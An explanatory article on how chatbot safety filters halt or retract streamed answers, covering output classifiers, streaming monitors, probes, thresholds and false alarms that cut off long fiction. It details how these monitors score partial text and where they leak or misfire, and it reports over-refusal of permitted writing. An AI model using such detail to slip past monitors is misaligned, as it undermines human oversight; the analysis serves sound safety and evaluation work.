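# Why AI chatbots delete or cut off their answers midway: output classifiers, moderation after the fact, and the cost to long fiction

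## How a chatbot's answer reaches the screen and who can stop it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually show an answer while the language model behind them is still writing it. Sometimes the answer stops partway through, or disappears after the reader has seen it. The model may have stopped on its own, but the companies that run these services also use separate programs that check the text and can stop or remove it. In an external cutoff, a system other than the model ends the answer. The cutoff is a halt if it stops the writing but leaves the earlier text in place, and a retraction if it removes or replaces text the user has already seen.

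Fiction writers run into both. In the 2026 forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one writer described using Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models, to continue a scene in which a drunken superhero frees an eighteen-year-old from a slave collar that might explode. The continuation appeared on the screen bit by bit. In it, five seconds pass, nothing explodes, and the young man touches his bare neck. At about the words "He is free", the whole answer vanished. The writer knows how far it had got only from a screen recording.

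The user who started the thread said that for more than a year AI Studio had stopped an answer at the offending point, so a writer could reword something and continue, but that the notice "Content blocked" now replaced the entire answer. One reply, which reads as if it came from Google's staff, asked for a recording and said the filter seemed generally to be working as intended. These are users' reports, and users can't see which program removed the text or what triggered the removal.

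### From the model to the screen

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each one on the prompt and everything it has written so far. This happens on the provider's servers. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming responses* describes two ways of sending the answer from there. By default, the server waits until the answer is complete and sends it in one piece. With streaming, the server sends each piece before the rest has been written. In OpenAI's example, a joke arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on, each in its own message. The app on the reader's laptop or phone joins the pieces.

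In the collar scene example, the writer's message first reaches the server, where an input filter can stop it before the model has produced a word. The filter may check more than the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on that model cover everything it reads, including memory, search results and files. A novelist who attaches four old chapters could therefore be blocked because of something in chapter two. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also lists requests that fail an input check and come back as an error.

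If the message gets through, the model starts writing, and it usually stops because it has finished the answer. It can also write a refusal, a sentence or two in which it declines to go on, and the server passes this along like any other text. An answer can also stop because it reaches a length limit, regardless of what the text says. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes the maximum length that the developer sets for one answer from the context window, which is the total amount of text the model can handle at once. A long roleplay keeps adding to that total.

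While the model writes, an output classifier may be checking the text. If the classifier rates the text as bad enough, the server stops the model and the answer ends there. Anthropic's interface for developers labels this ending a "refusal", although the model itself did not refuse. Flagging an answer and stopping it are separate steps, and the second can fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on such filters, reports that a mistake in the test setup let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the answer.

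The app then receives the text and can show it, hide it, or replace it with a stock notice. In the AI Studio reports, the app appears to have removed the answer, though the instruction to do so may well have come from Google's servers. Finally, the connection between server and app can drop. Half a chapter left on the screen then looks much like a halt, and the closing message that would have given the reason the answer ended has probably been lost too.

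### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A classifier is a model that reads text and scores how likely the text is to belong to a category. OpenAI offers developers a free one that returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, plus an overall yes-or-no flag. It also accepts images. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

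That score is correct, because OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury, including a battle in a novel. OpenAI leaves it to whoever builds the app to decide whether such a scene is acceptable. It tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject.

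To turn a score into an action, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the verdict triggers a response. Here are four invented passages with invented scores for dangerous content:

- a birthday dinner, 0.03
- a knife fight in a thriller, 0.55
- a fictional doctor discussing an overdose, 0.72
- a working recipe for a poison, 0.91

With the threshold at 0.8, the filter stops only the recipe. At 0.5 it also stops the fight and the doctor, which are false positives if the provider's rules allow both scenes. At 0.95 all four get through, including the recipe. Real scores overlap more than these do, so a provider usually can't find a threshold that stops every such recipe without also stopping some permitted scenes.

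Minton (2026), in *‘There be Dragons’*, reports a fairly odd false alarm in which asking about dragons in a work of fiction set off the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable.

How often these refusals happen depends heavily on the tuning. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues used in their main test, set up to be as hard to beat as possible, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 of them. The threshold was not the only reason for the drop. The team had also written a much longer list of permitted content and narrowed the rules from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical weapons alone. With the broader rules restored, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

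Some published figures are flag rates, meaning the share of all traffic a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, for Anthropic's next system. The company's blog post on the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a slightly different claim. If 0.05% is everything the system flagged, false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

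### How a model learns to refuse

A model refusal comes from the model's training and involves no separate score or threshold. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly. If people consistently prefer a polite refusal to bomb-making instructions, the chatbot becomes more likely to refuse. Constitutional AI replaces part of this human work with written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model first criticised and revised its own answers to remove harmful content. It then went through reinforcement learning in which a model used the principles to label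 answers for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. With either method, the same network that writes the prose also learns to refuse.

### Two kinds of constitution

Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for two quite different things, and people mix them up all the time.

Claude's constitution is a long description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls the document a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves, but concedes that Claude's answers might not always live up to it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, mentions that its uses include producing synthetic training data and ranking responses. This training method descends from constitutional AI and acts on the model that talks to the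 user.

Constitutional classifiers are filters based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is restricted. A language model uses the list to write many sample questions and answers, and Anthropic trains separate models on those samples to distinguish permitted from restricted content. Claude's character plays no part in the filtering. A classifier can't apologise or suggest a different scene, and it allows a villain's speech only to the extent that its training examples have taught it to give such speeches a low score. Anthropic can also change the list and retrain the filter without changing Claude.

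Since 2025, the separation between the model and the system that checks it has become a little less clear. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it writes) instead of its text. Some of the evidence now comes from inside Claude, although Claude still doesn't decide when to stop.

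### Why providers add filters, and why streaming makes it hard

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still need a second system, because people find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round its refusals. Sharma and colleagues tried several setups on a sample of the prompts that testers had written for their bug-bounty programme. A model with no harmlessness training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Training reduced this to about 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and input and output classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because the testers had often changed what their questions meant to slip past the filters. In a separate automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against a trained model without classifiers and fewer than 5% against the same model with them.

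This is good evidence that the filters add something, but it comes from Anthropic and concerns weapons. It doesn't show that a filter for violence or romance in fiction, which the AI Studio users believe they ran into, has a comparable effect.

Filters also let a company release a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it. Anthropic knew the filter would also block many legitimate biology queries. Trained refusals alone probably wouldn't have allowed such a crude tradeoff.

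Streaming makes answers harder to check. OpenAI warns developers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate, and its own moderation scores arrive only once the full output is available. Suppose a chapter has got as far as "She tipped the white powder into his glass". The next line, which the model hasn't written yet, may bring a murder, a headache remedy or, conceivably, real instructions. A provider that wants to act at this point has to judge a prefix, the part of the answer produced so far, and estimate where it is going. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues does this at every token. A provider that streams the chapter but judges it only once it is finished will already have shown the user every word, and can then only take the text back. It could hold the chapter until the check is done, but the user would then look at an empty screen while the model wrote it.

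## How a classifier judges an answer that is not finished

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and each label usually applies to a whole answer. A person or another model reads the complete text and marks it harmful or harmless. But a classifier that monitors a streamed answer has to score every prefix, such as the first forty words, and the prefixes have no labels of their own.

The easiest way to label an unfinished answer is to give every prefix the label of the whole answer. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out that words such as "I", "The" and "This" then count as unsafe whenever they open an unsafe answer. Longer openings have the same problem.

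### Two stories with one opening

Suppose the training data contains two stories that both begin "Marta locked the laboratory door, tied back her hair and set four brown bottles on the bench." In one, she recognises her dead brother's handwriting on the bottle labels, and the rest of the story is about him. In the other, the narrator gives real quantities and temperatures for making a poison. The first story gets the label 0 (harmless) and the second gets 1 (harmful), even though the opening they share is harmless.

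Classifiers usually learn by minimising a penalty called binary cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a text the score p, the penalty is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0. So a score close to the label costs little and a confident wrong score costs a lot. Marta's opening turns up once with each label, and the classifier can only give it one score, because the words are identical. The average penalty is

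−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

If half of the stories with this opening turn harmful, the average penalty is 2.31 at p = 0.01, 1.20 at p = 0.1, and 0.69 at p = 0.5, where it is lowest. More generally, if a share q of them turn harmful, the penalty is lowest at p = q. Training therefore pushes the score on the bench scene towards 0.5, although the scene itself is harmless.

A score of 0.5 is the correct estimate of how often such a text ends up harmful, at least in this training data, but it is a bad description of the text so far. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the score is for. If the provider sets the threshold at 0.4, the system cuts off both stories at the bench.

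The share q also comes from the training set, which may be nothing like real use. Developers deliberately include many harmful examples, but very few laboratory scenes in novels end in a working recipe. Choosing the threshold on ordinary conversations partly corrects for this. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs partly on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on its longer, multi-turn exchanges. But the same threshold applies to every kind of opening, so the provider can't raise it for laboratory scenes alone.

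In real data, a long opening rarely repeats word for word. But a neural network gives similar scores to similar texts, so a few hundred laboratory scenes can affect each other's scores much as Marta's two stories do.

### Anthropic's output classifier of January 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier by giving each partial answer the label of the full answer, so that each score would predict how the full answer would turn out.

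The team fine-tuned a Claude model (trained it further for this one task). They added a value head, a small layer that turns the network's internal activations at each token into a single number. A standard function then converts this number to a value between 0 and 1. The network keeps its intermediate results from earlier tokens, so it doesn't reprocess the chapter each time the chatbot adds a word.

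This classifier receives only the answer, not the prompt, so its score does not depend directly on whether the user asked for a novel or a recipe.

The value head was less accurate, for both inputs and outputs, than having the classifier produce its verdict as the next word of a text, the way a chatbot answers a question. The team used this second method for the input classifier but kept the value head for outputs because it made streaming simpler to implement.

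The training penalty has two parts:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, over every prefix, of the cross-entropy between the label of the whole answer and the score on that prefix

The next-token loss is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly. It is used here for regularisation, which roughly means keeping the network from drifting too far from what it has already learned about language, and λ sets its weight. The sum includes a term for every prefix, each with a copy of the whole answer's label, so an answer of 500 tokens contributes 500 terms with the same label. In the poison story, even the tokens describing Marta tying back her hair are therefore labelled harmful.

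### Why the highest score so far matters

The score on a prefix can mean two things. It can be the value head's score at the current token, or it can be the cumulative maximum, the highest score at any token up to now. Here are both for one harmless sentence, with invented scores:

| Text added | Current score | Highest so far |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| tipped | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the white powder | 0.35 | 0.35 |
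| into his glass | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| and stirred until | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| the aspirin dissolved | 0.08 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops the answer at "glass". The classifier never produces the low score of 0.08, because the answer ends before the model writes about the aspirin. The system can't reverse a decision to stop, and the cumulative maximum likewise never decreases.

In use, the current score and the cumulative maximum stop the answer at the same token, since the first score above the threshold also raises the maximum above it. The choice between them affects what the classifier learns. This sentence is labeled 0, so every high score is penalized. With the current scores, the penalties for the six rows add up to 2.39, of which the spike at "glass" accounts for 1.20. With the cumulative maximum, they add up to 4.20, and the spike accounts for 3.61, because its 0.70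 counts again in each of the two later rows. A false alarm at token 100 of a 2,000-token story would count 1,901 times if nothing later scored higher. That weight seems about right, since the reader would lose the remaining 1,900 tokens.

The cumulative maximum also helps with Marta's opening. Suppose the opening is 100 tokens long, half of the stories turn harmful, and the classifier can tell them apart perfectly as soon as the opening ends. In the harmful stories, the maximum then jumps to nearly 1, whatever the opening scored. In the harmless stories, the maximum stays at the opening's score until the end. If every story continues for another 300 tokens, the opening score with the lowest total penalty is 100 / (2 × 100 + 300) = 0.2 instead of 0.5. If they continue for 1,900 tokens, it is about 0.05.

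This calculation is idealised, and Sharma and colleagues report only that the cumulative maximum improved performance in their experiments. The calculation also depends on the training data containing long, harmless stories with sinister openings. The published list of permitted topics for their chemical-weapons classifier includes movie reviews, persuasive essays and the chemistry of fireworks, but no fiction. The team also added a general pool of harmless text, which may have contained some fiction.

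The drawback of the maximum is that only the highest-scoring token gets any correction from a given prefix, and this can make training unstable. With the current score, each token gets its own. The team therefore blended the two:

score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the row "and stirred until" has a blended score of 0.55, halfway between 0.40 and 0.70.

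To find out whether the classifier reacts early enough, the team took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, cut each one that the output classifier had blocked at the token where its score crossed the threshold, and had a language model check what was left. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. This is a good result for streaming. But the test used only attacks, so it doesn't measure how many harmless texts such a quick classifier would cut short. The same system flagged about 26% of the questions in one set of hard but harmless chemistry problems.

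### Labels for sentences and words

A developer can label each part of an answer separately instead of copying one label to every part. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Judgment to Interference* for FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers. Roughly 12,800 of the answers are harmful.

A language model first labelled every sentence as harmful or harmless. The team then used a grammatical rule to label the words. Every word in a harmless sentence counts as harmless. In a harmful sentence, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, but function words such as "of" and "the" don't. In the poison story, the mention of Marta's hair would now count as harmless, and "heat" and "flask" would count as harmful only in the sentences that give the recipe.

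This is crude, and the team concede that it may miss nuances of meaning. They had tried two more sophisticated methods, including asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but judged by hand that neither gave reasonable labels. Even so, the labels show how wrong copying can be, since only about 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in the harmful answers are labelled harmful.

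Li and colleagues used FineHarm to train what they call the Streaming Content Monitor. One part of it scores each token, using the prompt and everything written so far. During training, another part scores the whole answer from its last token. A third penalty ties the two together:

−ln(1 − w + w × t)

Here w is the score of the whole answer and t is the highest score of any token in it. If w is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If some token reaches 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. So when the whole answer gets a high score, the penalty pushes at least one token's score up too, and this raises the token scores while the answer is still incomplete.

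The penalty only works in one direction. When w is close to 0, the penalty almost disappears whatever the tokens score, so it does almost nothing to prevent false alarms in harmless answers. This shows in two of the three model sizes the team tested. In the largest, adding the penalty raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but it also raised false alarms from 0.7% to 2.3%. In the middle size, the penalty reduced false alarms.

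The monitor stops an answer once it has scored k tokens as harmful, and the team picked k between 1 and 10. The provider can raise k to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more harmful answers. The tokens don't have to be consecutive, and the count never resets. That probably doesn't matter much in a short answer, but in a long murder mystery, one stray hit per chapter would eventually add up to k and stop the answer.

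The monitor matches full-text detection after reading, on average, only the first 18% of an answer. The two smaller versions scored very close to full-text detectors of the same size (97.9 against 98.2 for the middle one, on a scale to 100 that combines missed harm and false alarms). The largest version scored higher than its full-text counterpart, but that counterpart did oddly badly, scoring below much smaller detectors.

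The 18% figure is the average point at which the monitor stopped *harmful* answers. The monitor has to check a harmless answer all the way to the end, and can raise a false alarm at any point.

In the paper's tests, the full-text detectors did much worse on unfinished text. The largest one wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless answers when run on the complete text and about 37% when run during generation. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size wrongly flagged 2.3%.

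### Finding the turn, or forecasting it

Marta's poison story turns at some point from a scene into a recipe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a monitor designed to locate such points automatically. The monitor's streaming version labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe.

To label the training data, the team cut each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue from there. A token passed the first test if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. But models may write something harmful after almost any opening if the prompt is bad enough, so another large model read only the text up to that token and decided whether it was already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what came next. The team labeled everything before the first token that met both conditions as safe, and gave everything from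 that token on the label of the whole answer. Marta's bench scene might fail the continuation test, but the second model should find nothing wrong with it, so its label would stay "safe".

In use, the monitor flags an answer only after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so a single spike doesn't trigger it. It scores about two points lower on average than the team's full-text version, a small gap for a system that can't see the rest of the answer.

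Kavumba and colleagues drop the second check and train their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For each prefix, they sample four continuations from each of four models, have a safety model score the 16 completed answers, and use the average score as the training target. If 2 of the 16 continuations of the bench scene were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.125. They give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor that looks for the point where an answer turns harmful may still call this prefix safe because it contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard should give it a high score.

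Like the target that copied labels produce, this one is a share of harmful continuations. But 16 samples give a usable estimate for each opening, while the training set usually has just one ending. The estimate now depends on the models that write the continuations instead of on how many harmful stories the developer happened to collect. The team warns against using models that refuse too often or make every opening look risky.

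For a novelist, the choice between the two approaches matters in principle. A forecasting monitor can stop a scene because most scenes like it turn harmful, even if this one would have stayed harmless. A monitor that waits for harmful text to appear lets the scene run, but risks showing the start of something harmful. Kavumba and colleagues compared false alarms on only one set of harmless answers, where the largest versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard had nearly equal rates, 4.5% and 4.6%. Those answers share a lot of vocabulary with dangerous requests, so they test whether a monitor wrongly flags text because of its words, but not really whether it does so because of a sinister opening.

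### False alarms on partial text

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges the text at the end of each sentence instead of at each token. It would judge the powder sentence only once, after the aspirin has been mentioned. This doesn't help if the aspirin only appears in the next sentence, and the reader has to wait slightly longer for the text. The team trained the monitor on 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, they took most of the partial versions from around the first unsafe sentence, so that the monitor would learn where an answer becomes unsafe.

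They also measured false alarms in a way that suits streaming. A harmless answer counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any point, even if the finished text would have passed. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming monitor that needs no token-level labels, likewise counts an answer as unsafe if a monitor triggers at any time. The table below shows the false alarm rates on four public test sets. The last two columns are for full-text classifiers that Yu and colleagues ran on unfinished answers.

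| Test set | SentGuard | Qwen3Guard, streaming | Qwen3Guard, full-text | WildGuard, full-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 7.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 15.2% | 15.3% | 20.2% | 26.0% |
| XSTest | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 4.5% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 11.0% |

SentGuard's overall false-alarm rate is 7.41%, including a fifth set, StreamSafe, which its team built. Qwen3Guard's streaming version has a slightly lower rate on two of the four public sets, so neither is clearly ahead. Both raise fewer false alarms than the full-text classifiers on every set.

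The gap is much wider on StreamSafe, where the answers include the model's written reasoning and the harm tends to appear later. The full-text Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of harmless answers at some point, while the streaming version flagged 13%. Together with the results from Li and colleagues, this is fairly strong evidence that providers shouldn't use a classifier trained on finished answers to judge unfinished ones.

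The absolute rates are harder to interpret because some "false alarms" are probably disagreements about the rules. The Qwen Team found that the same classifier could fit one test set well and be far too strict on another, because the people who built the sets had used different standards. Qwen3Guard's rules, like OpenAI's violence category, cover depictions of violence, so a flagged sword fight may not be an error.

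### Short answers and long stories

Most of these tests use answers much shorter than a chapter of a novel. Based on FineHarm's published totals, its harmful answers average about 416 words and its harmless ones about 216. Stopping 18% of the way through an average harmful answer therefore means stopping after roughly 75 words, and the 2.3% false-alarm rate applies to harmless answers about as long as a paperback page. A 4,000-word chapter is more than eighteen times as long, and a single false alarm anywhere in it is enough to cut it off.

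The harm in the test answers also comes very early. The Qwen Team tested timing on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. In about 86% of them, the monitor's first flag fell inside the marked sentence. But Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote that in 91% of these answers the marked sentence is the first one. A useless monitor that flagged every answer at its opening words would therefore score about 91%, better than the real one. SentGuard catches 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but this result has a similar limitation. It shows that the monitor is quick when an answer starts badly, but is little evidence of how it would handle a story that first becomes unsafe on page nine.

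The kind of text also matters, because none of the test sets here is built around long fiction. In FineHarm, nearly all the harmful answers respond to harmful prompts. Typically, someone asks for something dangerous and a model starts to provide it. A thriller may contain pages of frightening material that never becomes usable for harm, and its characters lie, threaten each other and handle poison as part of the plot.

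So the comparisons between monitors probably carry over to stories better than the rates do. A full-text classifier that too readily flags the first half of a short answer would probably do the same with the first half of a murder mystery. But nobody can work out from 2.3% or 7.41% how many chapters a novelist will lose. To find out, someone would have to run the monitors on long, harmless stories with scenes like Marta's and count how many finish without a flag.

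## How Anthropic's deployed classifiers decide to halt an answer

A provider can only use a monitor on real conversations if it takes little enough computing power to run on all of them and rarely interrupts harmless ones. In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system designed to do both and report some results from live traffic. The system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

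Suppose a novelist asks Claude for the next chapter of Marta's story. The system works in four steps:

1. Claude starts writing. At every token, a probe turns Claude's internal activations into a score.
2. The system averages this score with the scores just before it.
3. If the average passes a first threshold, a second classifier examines the prompt together with the unfinished chapter.
4. The system combines the two scores. If the result passes a second threshold, the chapter ends there.

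On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 5 in 10,000, as scoring high enough to stop.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

The 2025 system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, and the second never received the prompt. But whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" is baking advice if the user asked about bread, and possibly dangerous instructions if the user asked about a toxin. A classifier that receives only the answer has to give it the same score in both cases, just as it had to give Marta's opening a single score.

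An exchange classifier judges the answer together with its prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. It stores its intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess a long prompt for every batch. The team needed no special training method. They gave their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, the answers as well as the prompts.

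Anthropic's exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, to catch harmful answers that look harmless on their own. This could also prevent some false alarms, because a page of drug doses is less suspicious after a request for a hospital drama. On live traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the paper's version of the older system refused 0.073%, although the team had set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The lower rate is weak evidence of fewer false alarms, since the two systems guarded different Claude models and the rates come from different weeks.

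The extra context can also count against a writer. If chapter three contains a poisoning, the classifier may still evaluate that chapter when the writer asks for the wedding in chapter nine. The classifier processes a note that everything is fiction the same way it processes the rest of the text.

### A cheap check on every token

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model had to process every answer. The team first addressed this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of traffic, to a classifier about three times its size. Together with newer models and other engineering, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

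A cascade also makes false alarms at the first stage much less serious. If the probe in the January system could stop answers by itself, it would stop about one in 18 answers at its usual threshold. Because it can only trigger a second check, Anthropic can set its threshold low and still interrupt very few users.

In the first cascade, the small model still accounted for about 77% of the cost, since it had to process every exchange. The team therefore replaced it with a probe. Claude has to compute its activations anyway to choose the next token, and the probe only multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results:

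z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations from every layer of the network at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The result z_t is a logit, a score that can be any number. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, 3 to about 0.95, and −3 to about 0.05.

The paper uses Google's Gemma models to estimate how much computation a probe saves over a separate classifier. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. Anthropic says the whole January system would add roughly 1% to the computation used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the computation used by the model it guarded.

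The probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, so it can misclassify a murder mystery like any other classifier. Anthropic's blog post compares its signal to Claude's "gut intuitions", which makes it sound more discerning than it is. On harmless scientific requests, the probe alone raised more flags than the text classifiers did. Its weights apply only to the model it was built for, so Anthropic needs a new probe for each new model, and a false-alarm rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

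### Smoothing the scores

A single token can score high for no good reason. In the sentence about the white powder, the score might jump at "glass" and fall again a few words later. To stop such a jump from condemning the whole text, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on an average of the last M scores:

smoothed score at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

M is 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen scores are −4 and the one at "glass" is 8. A score of 8 alone would give a probability above 0.999. But the average is (15 × (−4) + 8) / 16 = −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04, so the story continues.

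If the text does turn into a recipe, the scores stay high and the average rises a little later. If the scores jump from −4 to a steady 3, for example, the average becomes positive at the tenth high-scoring token. With a threshold of 0, the reader would see about seven more words than without smoothing.

In deployment, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. Each new score moves the average a fixed fraction of the way towards that score. With an illustrative fraction of one-tenth, the spike at "glass" raises the average from −4 to −2.8, and the ordinary tokens that follow lower it again.

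Smoothing only removes short spikes. If a pathologist in a thriller spends a page explaining how a poison works, the score may stay high for 300 tokens, and the average will then be high as well.

### A penalty that spares the opening

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so the probe faces the problem of shared openings too. Ordinary cross-entropy would push its score for Marta's bench scene towards the share of such stories that turn harmful. The team avoids this by giving each token's penalty a different weight:

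loss = the sum over all tokens of weight_t × cross-entropy between the label and the smoothed score at t

weight_t = exp(s_t / τ) / the sum over all tokens of exp(s / τ)

Here s_t is the smoothed score at token t. The second formula, a softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting more weight. The temperature τ controls how much more. A very large τ makes the weights nearly equal, while a τ close to 0 puts almost all the weight on the highest score. The team used τ = 1.

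Here is a story with three passages, simplified to one invented score for each:

| Passage | Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty if the story is harmful | Penalty if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta sets out the bottles | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| She reads the labels | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| She mixes something | 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If the third passage is a real recipe, the softmax-weighted penalty is 0.06. With equal weights it would be 2.69, almost all of it from the low scores on the first two passages. Those scores should be low, because nothing harmful has happened yet. Equal weights would train the probe to raise them anyway, which the softmax weighting mostly avoids.

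If the story is harmless and the third passage is a false alarm, the weighted penalty is 3.04, compared with 1.03 for equal weights. The difference would be much greater in a story of 2,000 tokens, because equal weights would reduce the penalty for a short false alarm to almost nothing. The formula's second way of limiting false alarms is to give a confident wrong flag nearly the full penalty, however long the story is. This matches the effect in use, where a single wrong flag would end the whole story.

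The probe has to learn which passage contains the recipe without a label marking it. Early in training, the passages have similar scores and therefore similar weights. But bench scenes also appear in harmless stories, which lowers their scores, while recipes appear almost only in harmful ones. As the recipe's score rises, it receives most of the weight, and the penalty on the opening shrinks.

The cumulative maximum in the 2025 classifier served a similar purpose, but it corrected only the highest-scoring token. The softmax corrects every token with a high score, so training should be steadier. The team compared such training methods by holding refusals on WildChat at 0.1% and counting how many attacks got through, so the comparison doesn't measure how many false alarms either the smoothing or the weighting prevents.

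### Combining the two scores

After an escalation, the system computes

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The second classifier is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model that judges the text of the exchange. If the probe gives Marta's chapter a 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25, a probability of about 0.44. If the probe gives it a 5 instead, the final score is 1.40, a probability of about 0.80. With the second threshold at 0.5, the chapter continues in the first case and stops in the second, even though the classifier rated it as harmless both times. A low classifier score can therefore offset a mildly suspicious probe score, but it can't always override the probe.

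Combining two scores helps most when the two systems make different mistakes. The probe and the text classifier agreed less often than two text classifiers did. But the team measured this on attempted attacks, and the result may not carry over to harmless fiction, where a disagreement could keep a scene from being cut off.

Against human attackers, the finished system held up better than any of the earlier versions in the paper.

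### What the refusal rates measure

Anthropic's published rates range from 44% to less than 0.04%, partly because they measure different things. In the table below, the first three rows come from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues. "All four" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Restricted content | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
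| 2025 prototype | All four | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved 2025 method | All four | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved 2025 method | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | All four | Live traffic | 0.073% refused |
| Exchange classifier alone | All four | Live traffic | 0.038% refused |
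| Cascade of two text classifiers | All four | Live traffic | 0.036% refused |
| January 2026 system, with probe | All four | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.050% flagged |

The last figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. A system in shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without acting on the results, so these flags probably didn't stop any answers. According to the paper's appendix, however, all four rates come from the first week after each deployment.

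In its blog post, Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% comes from a filter for chemical weapons only, and it rests on so few extra refusals that chance alone could easily have made it 0.25% or 0.55%. The paper's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the new system's rate is only about a third lower than that. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system did. Compared with those two, the final system mainly needs less computation and protects better.

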